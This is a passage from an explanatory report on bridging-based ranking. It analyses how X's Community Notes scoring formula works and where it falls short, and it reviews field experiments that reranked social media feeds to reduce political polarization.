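| One side helpful, the other not helpful | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

A larger side can't simply outvote a smaller one. Suppose 90 raters at +1 find a note helpful and 10 raters at −1 do not. The note has 90% approval overall, but its intercept is only about 0.02. With many ratings from both sides, the intercept in this example comes close to

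(average rating on one side + average rating on the other) ÷ 2 − 0.5,

which gives each side equal weight whatever its size. The threshold of 0.40 therefore asks for an average of 0.9 across the two sides. A note that one side approves unanimously still needs an average rating of 0.8 from the other.

The intercept also differs from max-min because it involves averaging. The three school-budget posts can test this difference if each approval counts as a helpful rating and everyone else's vote counts as a not-helpful one.

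| Post | Approval in A and B | Lowest rate | Polis product | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Group B wants your children to fail" | 61%, 4% | 4% | 0.03 | −0.17 |
| Group A's candidate sets out a budget plan | 90%, 30% | 30% | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| What each school would lose | 55%, 52% | 52% | 0.29 | 0.03 |

All three rules put the attack last. Max-min puts the school-by-school account clearly ahead of the candidate's plan. The Polis product puts it only narrowly ahead, and five more approvals from Group A would reverse the order in favour of the plan. The intercept puts the plan first, because strong support on one side partly makes up for weak support on the other. None of these posts would come near the 0.40 threshold. That high threshold is much of the reason notes need approval from both sides, so a platform that ranked a whole feed by the intercept, with no threshold, would lose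 part of the protection that notes get.

The example also exaggerates how well the model detects one-sided support, because it puts everyone at +1 or −1, and the model treats mild partisans almost like neutral raters. In Selvam and colleagues' data, most of the range of real raters' factors lies between −0.5 and 0.5. If all the approving raters are at +0.5 and nobody else rates the note, the intercept tends to 0.22 instead of 0.08. At +0.2 it tends to 0.42, and about 180 unanimous ratings would be enough to pass 0.40 without any from the other side.

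X's further checks may stop many such notes. Laprevotte found that, of the notes X published from November 2025 to August 2026, 2.2% had fewer than three ratings from one side of the line when X decided to publish them, and 7.3% had no rating from a strongly placed rater on one side. Most published notes have support from both ends, but the formula does not explicitly require it.

### Why the score also measures volume

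A note that everyone likes does not start with a score of 0.5. The penalty pulls its intercept towards zero, and a few ratings are too weak to resist the pull. Call a rating's leftover the part that remains after subtracting the global mean, the rater's intercept and the factor product. If a note has *k* ratings, Laprevotte shows that

note intercept = average leftover × *k* ÷ (*k* + 8.97).

The penalty has the same effect as starting every note with about nine "ghost" ratings whose leftover is zero. Each ghost rating matches exactly what the model would expect from an average note, so it doesn't count as a "not helpful" vote. The number is about nine because X's formula averages the errors over ratings but the penalties over notes. There are about 60 ratings per note, so a penalty of 0.15 on one note weighs as much as 0.15 × 60 = 9 ratings.

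In the example, each "helpful" rating leaves 0.5. Ten unanimous ratings, five from each side, give a score of 0.5 × 10 ÷ 18.97 = 0.26. Twenty give 0.35, thirty-five give 0.398, and thirty-six give 0.4003, just over the threshold. A hundred give 0.46. The number of ratings needed depends on the assumed mean of 0.5 and on raters with no leniency either way. Approval from stricter raters leaves more than 0.5, so a note would need fewer ratings to pass.

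Whether a note passes thus depends on both the quality and the number of its ratings. A note with 100 ratings needs an average leftover of 0.44, a note with 50 needs 0.47, and a note with 10 needs 0.76. This keeps a note from being published just because its first few readers happened to like it, and it makes support harder to fake. But it also holds back good notes that few people rate. Laprevotte reconstructed the core model and found 529,847 notes that passed all of its main checks except the intercept. About a third of them, 178,783, had an average leftover high enough to pass if ratings of the same quality kept arriving. Yet among the older notes in that group, 44% got no more ratings from established raters after the first day.

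Published accounts of the formula differ on how strong this effect is. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) adds up the errors instead of averaging them, so each note starts with the equivalent of 0.15 ghost ratings, not nine. Selvam and colleagues' equation applies the penalty once per rating, so the pull doesn't depend on how many ratings a note has. For a note with ten unanimous ratings, the intercept is 0.26 in Laprevotte's version, 0.49 in *Two Fault Lines* and 0.43 in Selvam and colleagues' equation, so only Laprevotte's version puts the note below 0.40. The fit in *Two Fault Lines* almost perfectly separates the notes X published from those it rejected, but this tests the order of the scores, not their scale. The paper also found that a note's chance of publication rises steeply with its number of ratings. This fits Laprevotte's version best, but the evidence is weak because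 published notes also attract more ratings.

### When a supporting rating lowers the score

One might expect another "helpful" rating never to hurt a note. In the core model it can, for two reasons.

Because of the ghost ratings, a helpful rating can lower a note's intercept. The intercept is a kind of average, so a new rating with a leftover below the current average pulls it down. The note with 36 unanimous ratings has an intercept of 0.4003. If a lenient rater in the middle of the line, with a rater intercept of 0.2, also marks it helpful, the leftover is only 0.3 because the model expected 0.7 from this person. The new intercept is (18 + 0.3) ÷ (37 + 8.97) = 0.398, and the note no longer qualifies. Laprevotte states that, for a note at the threshold, any supporting rating with a leftover below 0.40 lowers the intercept.

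The other reason is that the model reinterprets earlier ratings. Suppose 30 raters, all with a viewpoint factor of +0.3 and no tendency to rate leniently or harshly, have rated a note, 20 of them "helpful" and 10 "not helpful". The note's intercept is 0.095 and its factor is 0.14. Then a strong partisan at +1 rates it helpful. With the raters' numbers held fixed, the note's factor rises to 0.21 and its intercept falls to 0.085. The partisan's rating suggests that the earlier, milder approval came from shared viewpoint, so the model attributes less of it to the intercept and more to the factor.

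If the same partisan had marked the note "not helpful", the intercept would have risen to 0.123. Their viewpoint predicted that they would like the note, so their disapproval makes viewpoint a worse explanation for the others' approval. Selvam and colleagues derive this result mathematically and call it counterintuitive. People who want to manipulate scores could exploit it.

Both effects are small in these examples, and neither shows that the model usually mismeasures support. But they mean contributors can't be promised that approving a note always brings it closer to publication.

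### What it means to put everyone on one line

The rater factor is a single number, so the model assumes that disagreement runs along one line. X says it uses one factor to avoid overfitting (treating chance patterns in the data as real) and expects to add more factors as the data grow. In the United States, a left-right line captures much of this disagreement, but two people with the same politics can differ in how much they trust health agencies, official statistics or large news outlets.

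Suppose there are four equal groups of raters: trusting and distrustful people on the left, and trusting and distrustful people on the right. A note cites a public health agency, and the trusting people on both sides mark it helpful while the distrustful people do not. If the model has only a left-right dimension, each side is evenly split, so the note's intercept and factor are both zero, and it looks like a note that nobody feels strongly about. With a second dimension for trust, the intercept is still zero but the second factor is 0.5, which shows that trust divides the raters.

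Andreou and Sirivianos looked for such a line in 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes. They refitted the model with zero, one, two and three factors and checked how well each version predicted ratings left out of the fit. On the most recent data, the typical error was 0.377 with intercepts alone, 0.309 with one factor, 0.290 with two and 0.289 with three. The second factor reduced the error about a quarter as much as the first, and the third barely reduced it.

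They then tested whether the second factor describes raters or only topics. They estimated each rater's position from notes on eight other subjects and used it to predict ratings of notes about COVID and the war in Ukraine. The second factor cut prediction error by 0.064 for COVID and 0.070 for Ukraine, more than the first factor did (0.049 and 0.031). When they shuffled the second-factor positions among raters, the gain disappeared. This is strong evidence that raters have a second viewpoint that stays consistent across subjects.

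There is weaker evidence for what that viewpoint represents. Andreou and Sirivianos call it trust in institutions because notes on COVID and Ukraine have the most extreme scores on it. But the second factor from the test on new subjects correlated only weakly (0.26) with the one they had labelled trust.

X seldom publishes notes that split raters along the second line. Andreou and Sirivianos looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided raters politically. X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second line, and 11.7% of those that caused the most. The notes that caused the most disagreement also have low intercepts in the two-factor model, so the use of a single factor is not what keeps them from being published. X's single-factor version does lose the information that a coherent group of raters found them helpful.

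Adding a second line could let some notes through and block others. If the distrustful people in the health-agency example never rated the note, the ratings would show unanimous approval from left and right, and the one-line model's intercept would tend towards 0.5. A model with both lines would give the note about 0.08, because its support came only from trusting people. Andreou and Sirivianos leave open whether a note should need agreement on both lines, which is stricter than the present rule, or on either one, which is looser.

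The line also reflects the people who rate most. A small minority of raters cast most of the ratings, and Andreou and Sirivianos warn that if these raters do not represent the wider community, the factors may not either. Max-min with stated groups avoids that problem, since Israeli and Palestinian participants remain separate groups however often each votes, but it can only bridge the divides that its organizers thought to ask about.

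### What X has added around the core model

Few of X's decisions now depend on the core formula alone. Besides the core scorer, Andreou and Sirivianos list an expansion model, topic models and models for particular groups of raters. Each model still represents viewpoint as a single number. X also filters out ratings from people whose past ratings have proved unhelpful, and uses the reasons that raters tick when they judge a note. Selvam and colleagues mention further safeguards, including a search for cliques of accounts that rate the same notes and a waiting period in which a provisionally helpful note collects more ratings.

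The most important recent addition is the Gaussian scorer, a second learned model that X put into production in November 2025. According to Laprevotte, it can publish notes with fewer ratings once the core model has made an initial assessment of them. In an inquiry into Community Notes by the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, a public comment links the new scoring method to criticism that notes appear too slowly.

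Because of these additions, the worked example's threshold of 36 unanimous ratings applies to the core formula, not to every note on X today. In Laprevotte's reconstruction, only 59.2% of the notes that X published from November 2025 to August 2026 met both core conditions, an intercept of at least 0.40 and a factor between −0.5 and 0.5. Some of the gap arises because the reconstruction reproduces the core scorer only moderately well, but other scorers also publish notes that the core model would leave waiting.

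### What the rule does not guarantee

The Community Notes rule is good at identifying notes that people on both sides of its main dividing line tend to like, but this describes typical cases. A guarantee would hold for every possible set of ratings. For example, it could ensure that any group above a certain size can block a note it rejects. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) write in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that methods of this kind have had practical success but "lack formal theoretical guarantees".

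The gap is easiest to see with a minority that doesn't line up with the main disagreement. Suppose 1,000 neutral raters, spread evenly along the line, judge a note, and all but 80 find it helpful. The 80 belong to one religious community, sit on both sides of the line's midpoint, and unanimously reject the note. The intercept is 420 ÷ 1,008.97 = 0.42 and the factor is zero, so the note passes both core conditions. If Polis had recognized the 80 as a cluster, its product would have been about 0.01. But that protection depends on the clustering, and the Computational Democracy Project acknowledges that the Polis score can change a great deal with how the software draws the groups.

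Chooi and colleagues propose choosing one statement from many with the proportional veto core, a rule from voting theory that protects groups without naming them in advance. A coalition of voters can block a statement if its members all prefer the same set of alternatives to it, and that set's share of all the alternatives is greater than the share of voters outside the coalition. If 100 voters are choosing among ten statements, 30 of them can block one if they all prefer the same eight others, while 60 need to agree on only five. A small group can therefore block only the statements it likes least, and a larger group can block more.

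In simulations with preferences that a language model generated for invented people, Chooi and colleagues found that ordinary voting rules sometimes chose statements that do badly by this standard, while a method that sampled voters and statements reliably found good ones. The guarantee depends on the pool of alternatives. If the pool contains many versions of one proposal, a coalition must prefer more statements to that proposal in order to block it, so whoever generates the pool can influence the outcome.

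Laprevotte instead leaves X's estimates of the raters in place. To pass, a new note needs evidence at least as strong as the evidence behind five notes that X has already published, which means matching or beating each of them on eight measures, including support and opposition from each side. The note must still pass after one hypothetical hostile rating is added, and no rejected note may have had equally strong evidence. Under this rule, an additional supporting rating can never remove a note's approval, as long as the software does not re-estimate the raters in the meantime.

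In a replay of 857,256 notes, the rule published 75.4% of the notes that X had published, plus 35,945 others. Randomly sampled raters judged the additions about as helpful as the notes that only X had published, but less helpful than X's published notes overall (86% of ratings were favourable, against 91%). The guarantee would also let a few coordinated accounts push a note through more easily than they can now.

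Both proposals leave the ratings unchanged. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) points out that X's model gives all raters equal influence after adjusting for ideology. The paper adds a reliability score for each rater. Better ratings would not be enough for the proportional veto core, which requires people to compare statements with one another. Community Notes contributors rate each note separately and choose which notes to rate.

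## Feeds reranked for bridging: methods and field experiments

X holds back a Community Note until it has enough ratings, but a platform has to order new posts in a feed before any raters have judged them. To rank those posts for bridging, it needs a substitute for the missing ratings. It can score a post's wording, have a language model predict who would value the post, or treat the likes the post has already received as ratings.

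### Scoring the wording

Two arms of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the feed experiment by Stray and colleagues, ranked posts by their wording, using classifiers that Google's Jigsaw unit had trained on human ratings of 11,973 online comments. Given a pair of test comments, one with a quality such as compassion and one without it, the classifiers gave the right comment the higher score between 86% and 97% of the time, depending on the quality. The classifier for nuance got 88% of the pairs right, but Stray and colleagues dropped it because its scores on real posts depended mostly on length.

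The simpler of the two arms, Uprank Bridging, sorted posts by the average of six scores: reasoning, personal story, compassion, respect, curiosity and affinity (a reference to shared interests or outlook). The other, Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, used

score = *B* − ½ × *P* − ½ × *T*,

where *B* is the same average, *T* is the average for toxicity, insult, threat and identity attack, and *P* covers divisive rhetoric. *P* averages fearmongering, stereotyping and a combined score for moral outrage, scapegoating and alienation, whose classifiers gave very similar results.

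Suppose that a mother writes an angry account of her son's school closing, and that the classifiers give it 0.50 for *B*, 0.40 for *P* and 0.30 for *T*. The school board's polite notice gets 0.30, 0.04 and 0.02. Uprank Bridging puts the mother's post first, by 0.50 to 0.30. With the deductions, her post falls to 0.15 and the notice, at 0.27, overtakes it. (The numbers are invented.)

Moral outrage has little weight of its own in this formula. The maximum outrage rating alone lowers a post's score by 1/18, or 0.056, while the maximum insult rating lowers it by 0.125. An outraged post usually loses more than 0.056 because outrage tends to come with scapegoating and alienation, but the three together can subtract at most 0.167.

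Both arms reordered up to 50 posts at a time, and a typical post moved by about 30% of the length of the list. The classifiers read only text, including any written description of a picture that the platform supplied. The software did not move advertisements or uncaptioned photos and videos, so an AI-generated video with no caption or description stayed where the platform's engagement ranking had placed it.

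### Predicting who would value a post

The Diverse Approval arm came closer to scoring cross-group agreement by using a language model to predict what each party would value. OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini gave each political post one score from 1 to 5 for an average Republican and another for an average Democrat. A post qualified if both scores were at least 3, and the lower of the two became its bridging score. This is the max-min rule with predictions in place of votes. A post that scored 5 for Democrats and 2 for Republicans would therefore fail.

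The researchers replaced political posts in users' feeds with qualifying posts from a shared pool, which they gathered from news outlets with little political slant, civil society groups, governors and members of Congress. If a feed had little politics in it, the software added enough qualifying posts to bring the share to 15%. Stray and colleagues found that the classifier that identified political posts agreed with human labels 89% of the time. They did not systematically check the predictions of what Republicans and Democrats would value.

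A language model can also score posts for hostility. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (Jia, Lam and colleagues, 2023) turned social scientists' existing survey measures of anti-democratic attitudes, such as support for undemocratic practices, into scores for ranking posts. The method doesn't predict who will approve of a post, so it is further from measuring diverse approval than GPT-4o-mini's scores are, but it can detect an attack on political opponents as soon as someone posts it.

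### Treating likes as votes

Likes are a weak form of approval, but platforms have billions of them. If a platform knows or can infer which side its users are on, it can apply the max-min rule to like rates. Such a system must leave out angry emojis and probably replies, because the people a post attacks also react to it, as in the school-budget example. Unlike a text classifier, the method can't score an item until some people on both sides have seen it.

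Facebook used this method in a test on comments, which is known from the Haugen leak. Thorburn and Ovadya write in Nieman Lab that the leaked evidence suggests a better experience for users. But the finding that comments favored by this method drew fewer reports only compares kinds of comment. It does not show whether readers came to feel differently about their opponents.

*Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics* (Milli, Thorburn and colleagues) applied a bridging score to data on 70 million web addresses shared on Facebook. A simple version of the score could raise the quality of the websites at the top of the ranking, but it could also push down links about controversial topics. The study comes closer than the feed experiments to testing what a bridging rule promotes, but it recalculated the ranking from past data, so no users saw or responded to the new ranking.

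### The design of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Stray and colleagues ran their experiment in the United States from September 2024 to February 2025, through the presidential election and inauguration. They screened more than 250,000 people to find regular desktop users of Facebook, X or Reddit. About 17,000 installed a browser extension, and the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week make up the sample. The researchers assigned about 2,700 to a control group, which saw the platforms' own rankings, and about 1,400 to each of five treatment groups.

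The extension intercepted each batch of posts before it reached the user's screen and sent the text to the researchers' server, which returned an altered list. The extension also sent the control group's posts to the server, which returned them unchanged with the same half-second delay, so that users could not tell their group from how fast the page loaded.

Alongside the two wording arms and Diverse Approval, the Challenge tested two rankers that added other material:

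- Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of a feed with posts that cut against party stereotypes, such as a prominent conservative backing a Democrat. A language model screened the new posts for quality and rejected those it judged likely to be outrage-bait.
- Add News inserted stories on topics the user already followed, from 95 outlets with high reliability ratings. A quarter of the stories came from left-leaning outlets, half from moderate ones and a quarter from right-leaning ones. News made up at most 15% of the posts a user saw.

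None of the five arms used votes from real people on opposing sides.

Participants answered surveys at sign-up, just before the election, and in mid-January. The researchers compared the change in each treated person's answers with the control group's change over the same period, so a national shift in mood around the election should not distort the result. They had preregistered their main outcomes and the plan to pool all five arms, which limits their room to choose a flattering analysis afterwards.

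The wording arms started on 6 September and the others about a month later, except that the arms that inserted posts started later still on Facebook. The January survey therefore reflects three to four months of altered feeds, although the project collected data for six months. Only 3,739 people answered the January survey, but completion rates for the surveys were similar in the treated arms and the control group.

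### What the five arms did

With the arms pooled, the index of affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations (SD) relative to the control group. The index combines the feeling thermometer with questions about how comfortable people would be having friends from each party. The thermometer gap alone narrowed by about 1.5 degrees from an average of 40, which is roughly two and a half years of the long-run rise in the United States. The fall in the index was statistically significant at the 5% level, but the fall in the thermometer gap was significant only at the 10% level.

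About half of the narrowing came from people feeling less warmth towards their own party. Warmth towards the other side rose by 0.025 SD and warmth towards their own fell by 0.028 SD, but neither change was significant by itself. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. Support for political violence, empathy with the other side, well-being and knowledge of the news did not change measurably.

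Stray and colleagues tested ten main outcomes without adjusting the reported p-values for the number of tests. If there were no real effects and the tests were independent, at least one test would still be significant at the 5% level about 40% of the time. The polarization result has a p-value of about 0.02, which is respectable evidence for a single planned outcome but would not be significant after a strict correction for ten.

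The table gives each arm's estimate against the control group. A dagger marks results that are significant at the 5% level.

| Arm | Polarization index (SD) | Reported experience (SD) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† |
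| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 |

Stray and colleagues suggest that demoting toxic posts may matter, but they point out that the data cannot statistically distinguish the two wording arms. The experiment therefore does not establish that raising constructive posts has no effect unless a platform also demotes toxic ones. The data cannot distinguish the five arms from one another either. Each arm's estimate has a standard error of about 0.018 SD, so an effect must reach about 0.035 SD to be significant. If every arm had a true effect of 0.027 SD, each would reach significance about a third of the time. One or two of the five would then be expected to reach it, and two did. The results fit five equally good rankers as well as they fit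 two good ones and three useless ones.

This matters most for Diverse Approval, the only arm built on something like cross-group agreement. Its estimate of −0.011 SD is the smallest in the table, and its 95% confidence interval, about −0.046 to +0.024, includes both no effect and an effect as large as the best arm's. Even a clear null would have been hard to interpret, because nobody had checked whether GPT-4o-mini's simulation of the average Republican was accurate, and because the feed replaced political posts from accounts people followed with posts from strangers. The Challenge therefore gives some support for changing the tone and mix of a feed, but almost no evidence for or against ranking by diverse approval.

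### A small test with real votes

Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2026), in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, tested a ranking based on measured approval, though not on a live platform. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes the procedure. Five hundred Americans, half of them liberal and half conservative, upvoted, downvoted or ignored 72 short posts on six topics. Another 1,000 people gave their views on those topics, read a feed of three posts and answered again. Depending on the group, the posts were chosen at random, for the most engagement of any kind, for approval from the reader's own side, for approval from both sides, or for being most likely to make the group's judgments accurate.

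The feed of posts approved by the reader's own side produced the most polarized and least accurate beliefs. Readers also found its posts more insightful. The bridging feed brought liberals and conservatives closer together on some topics or measures, but not consistently, and Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen report only "partial support" for their prediction. *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026), a press summary from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, is more favourable, stating that bridging-based ranking "can help promote consensus".

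Random assignment and real votes make this a cleaner test of diverse approval than the Challenge's, but it is much further from ordinary use. Participants read three posts once and had nobody to reply to. The outcome was their opinion on each topic, and people can agree more about a topic such as social media regulation without liking each other better.

### Demoting hostile posts on X

Before the Challenge started, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a similar extension to change how much hostile political content people saw in their feeds (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024; final version in *Science*, 2025). A language model checked every political post for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts that expressed at least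 four counted as hostile. The researchers recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans whose feeds were at least 5% political. Each participant took part for ten days during July and August 2024, with an unaltered feed for the first three days.

Hostile posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw before the change. For some participants, the extension then pushed all hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91% compared with a control group. In a parallel experiment, it inserted extra hostile posts that matched the participant's own politics, which raised exposure by 23%.

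Seeing fewer hostile posts raised people's warmth towards the opposing party by 2.1 degrees on the 100-point thermometer, and seeing more lowered it by 2.5 degrees. Both results were only just significant (the interval for the rise runs from 0.15 to 4.06), but two separate experiments with effects in opposite directions are more convincing than either alone. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness in surveys inside the feed, but these differences had disappeared by the survey after the experiment. Three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their use of X, so they are unlikely to have adjusted their answers to please the researchers.

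The experiment shows that a ranker can change feelings by ranking posts on their content. It does not test cross-group agreement, since a post could express none of the eight attitudes and still please only one party. Participants were surveyed the day after treatment stopped, and Piccardi and colleagues do not know how long the warmth lasted.

Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 degrees with Piccardi and colleagues' 2.1 and see the start of a replicable line of research. However, the 2.1 degrees are a change in warmth towards opponents, while the 1.5 are a change in the gap between people's ratings of the two parties, which also shrinks when people rate their own side lower. The 2.1 is more comparable to the Challenge's result for feelings towards the other party, which was in the same direction but too small to distinguish from chance.

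### Why the Meta experiments found nothing

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta ran experiments on the feeds of Facebook and Instagram users. One replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one, another removed reshared posts, a third showed people less from sources that shared their politics, and a fourth removed political advertisements. None measurably changed affective polarization or other political attitudes.

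Stray's explanation, in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, is that Meta's experiments tested different algorithms. A chronological feed drops the engagement score but keeps every hostile post from the accounts a person follows. Showing fewer posts from like-minded sources changes whose posts people see but may not change the tone. Piccardi and colleagues similarly argue that earlier interventions changed the mix of sources or the order of posts and affected polarizing content only indirectly, so mixed results were likely.

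The argument is plausible, and it is supported by the Piccardi experiment, which directly targeted hostile posts and changed participants' feelings. But sample size and chance may also explain some of the difference between "no effect" and "a significant effect." A study with a standard error of 0.02 SD would miss an effect of 0.027 SD nearly three times in four. An experiment comparing a Meta-style feed with a bridging feed would settle the point, but nobody has run one.

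The experiments also rest on different ideas of what is wrong with feeds. Stray and colleagues cite research showing that most people seldom see misleading or untrustworthy material. They conclude that removing it can do little for the average user, so they mostly added or raised good posts. Piccardi and colleagues found hostile partisan posts in a tenth of their participants' feeds. Both findings can be true because a post can be hostile and accurate, and because Piccardi and colleagues excluded people who saw little politics. Manufactured outrage could count as either misleading material or hostile partisan content.

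### Whether effects this small matter

The obvious objection to the Challenge is that its effect was small. A meta-analysis that Stray and colleagues cite found that experiments designed to reduce partisan hostility had an average effect of 5.4 degrees, more than three times as large. Those were mostly one-off treatments, such as watching a video or having a conversation, and their effects fade. A platform can change its ranking for all its users at once and leave the change in place. Stray calls the effects of a ranking change "permanent, and potentially compounding", but the experiment supports only part of this. People's feelings still differed from the control group's after three or four months of treatment, by which time any novelty should have worn off, though whether the gap would keep growing is a guess.

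Another limitation is that the extension worked only on desktop computers, so it could not change what people saw on their phones, where most social media use happens. Stray and colleagues see this as a reason to expect a larger effect from a real launch. The screening requirement implies a rough upper limit, because participants had to report doing at least 30% of their social media use on a computer. If the effect grows in proportion to the share of use that the ranker controls, full coverage would multiply it by at most 3.3, to about 5 degrees. For someone who did half of their browsing on a desktop, the multiplier would be 2. Treating phones as well might therefore bring the effect up to that of the one-off treatments, but probably not beyond.

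The sample leaned left, with 62% identifying as Democrats or leaning Democratic, but the estimated fall in polarization was similar for Democrats (0.026 SD) and everyone else (0.032 SD), a difference well within chance. Reported experience worsened mainly among Democrats. The influence of other features of the sample is harder to check, since everyone was in the United States, used a desktop computer, and agreed to install research software during a bitter election. Among the participants who had not used X on their computers before treatment began, about half the total, the fall in polarization was 0.015 SD and not significant. That may mean that changes to X produced most of the overall effect, or only that half the sample is too small to detect an effect of this size.

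Stray and colleagues' most interesting reply is that changing a whole platform's ranking could also affect people outside the experiment. A browser extension changes what one reader sees without affecting the writers. If a whole platform changed its ranking, politicians, journalists and influencers would find that different posts succeeded, and some would write differently. Users who saw less hostility might also pass less of it on to friends. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, likewise argues that engagement-based ranking gradually changes the supply of posts that everyone sees. Short experiments on individuals, such as the tests of X's own feed, cannot detect such effects.

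Some evidence supports this reply. In the field experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, people who saw less toxic text also wrote less of it, and Stray and colleagues cite observations of publishers adjusting to changes in Facebook's algorithm. The claim that the total effect must be larger than 0.027 SD is still an inference. A maker of AI-generated posts who tests a thousand variants would also learn what a bridging ranker rewards, just as quickly as a conscientious reporter would. This learning would lead to some better posts, but also to some text written to score well on a classifier.

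### What bridging costs in engagement

Ranking by anything other than predicted engagement should reduce engagement, if the platform's predictions are good. The size of the reduction varies by platform and method. Thorburn and Ovadya report hearing from people inside the companies that well-meant changes sometimes lower engagement before it recovers and ends up higher, but that managers cancel the tests before the recovery. This is hearsay, though the Challenge ran long enough to look for such a pattern.

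Stray and colleagues report that time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. Participants averaged only about 3 minutes a day on X in a desktop browser, so the increase was about a tenth. They conclude that a platform's existing algorithm may not be the best available, even for business, and that a more civil feed need not lose money. They do not know why X differed from the other two.

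The headline figures need a correction or at least an explanation. Stray and colleagues present them as the average of all five arms, but their supplementary tables give the same values, to within a thousandth of a minute, for the two wording arms alone. The estimates for the five individual arms on X range from −0.51 to +0.48, with a simple average of +0.13. Most likely, results from the two wording arms ended up in the five-arm table. If so, the rise of 0.32 minutes on X applies to ranking by tone, not to prosocial ranking in general.

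Diverse Approval had the opposite effect. People in that arm spent half a minute a day less on X, about a sixth of the average, and engaged with fewer posts there. Their time on Facebook and Reddit hardly changed. In this experiment, the ranker closest to cross-group agreement reduced use of X, while the others increased it, and produced no detectable fall in polarization. One possible reason for the drop in use is that Diverse Approval replaced political posts X had chosen for each user with posts from a shared pool. Choosing bridging posts on subjects each user cared about might make the drop smaller.

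Users also reported slightly worse experiences. An index of experiences such as learning something useful or seeing something "bad for the world" fell by 0.038 SD across all arms. The Add News and Challenging Stereotypes arms accounted for most of the decline, while the arm that demoted toxic posts showed no significant drop. Stray suspects that news about the other side is dispiriting, and notes that the team could not refine the rankers with users first.

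The evidence from the Piccardi experiment on X is also mixed. The 2024 version reports no significant effect on time spent, reposts or likes. According to ScienceBlog and The Decoder's *study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, the published version found that people whose feeds had fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts, but responded at slightly higher rates to the posts they saw. The drop in use fits the finding by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues that hiding toxic text lowered use. It fits less well with the 2024 version's finding that hostile political posts drew no more engagement than moderate political ones. If hostility itself doesn't increase engagement, most of the drop may come from having less politics near the top of the feed.

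These results are evidence against the claim that civil feeds must be unprofitable, but weaker evidence that a platform would adopt one voluntarily. Nobody measured revenue, and a drop of a few per cent in time spent on Facebook would look large to a company that sells advertising by the view.

### Attitudes and minutes, but not spread

The feed experiments measured how people felt and how long they stayed, not whether outrage-bait, human or AI-made, reached fewer people overall. Moving a hostile post down a participant's feed makes that participant less likely to see it, as Piccardi and colleagues' 91% cut in exposure confirms. But the post kept circulating elsewhere on X, and a few hundred altered feeds could not noticeably slow its spread.

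A simple model shows what is missing. Suppose that a platform initially shows a post to some number of people, that each viewer reposts it with probability *s*, and that each repost brings in *m* new viewers. As long as *s* × *m* is less than 1,

total viewers = initial viewers ÷ (1 − *s* × *m*).

If each repost reaches 100 new people and 0.7% of viewers repost, the total audience is 3.3 times the initial one. If a calmer feed reduced the repost rate to 0.5%, the total would be 2 times the initial audience, a fall of 40%. Most experiments could not detect such a small change in the repost rate, but it would have a large effect on reach, and any cut in the initial audience would reduce reach further. The numbers are invented, and real reposts do not all reach the same number of people, but the example shows why network effects deserve serious attention.

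The closest actual measurement is the repost rate in the 2024 version of the Piccardi experiment. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts reposted 0.46% of what they saw, against 0.74% in the control group. Those who saw more hostile posts reposted 1.07%, against 0.52%. Both differences are in the direction that would slow the spread of hostile posts, but neither is statistically significant. The rates also cover all posts, so they don't show whether people became more selective about reposting hostile ones.

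No published field experiment or simulation appears to have measured how a bridging feed changes the total reach of manufactured outrage, and none has separated AI-generated posts from the rest. The simulations that Stray and colleagues cite concern polarization. To measure reach, a platform would have to apply bridging-based ranking to whole communities of connected users, leave comparable communities on the existing ranking, and count how many people in each saw posts that independent judges had identified as outrage-bait. Outside researchers can't run such an experiment with a browser extension. The judges would need a definition of outrage-bait that does not depend on the ranker's own classifier, because otherwise the test would only compare the classifier with itself.

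The Challenge's extension recorded 196 million posts and comments that participants saw, 1.2 million that they wrote, and 84 million likes, shares and other actions. Stray and colleagues plan to publish a companion paper on the toxicity of what people saw and wrote, and to release anonymized data. These data could show whether any arm reduced participants' exposure to outrage-bait, and perhaps to AI-generated posts, if those can be labeled reliably.

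Several members of the team are also building GreenEarth, an open-source recommendation system for Bluesky and other networks that use the same protocol. Users will be able to choose or design bridging feeds, and writers could see which posts do well in them. Since users will opt in, their feeds may be calmer only because calmer people chose them. Measuring the effect of the ranking itself would require some random assignment within GreenEarth.

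## Notes attached to posts: how far they reduce spread

Several teams have measured how a Community Note changes a post's total reach, but nobody has done the same for a bridging feed. The Community Notes studies were possible because X publishes every note, its ratings and the time it went on display. Researchers paid X for repost counts over time and compared them with the note data.

### From a request to a displayed note

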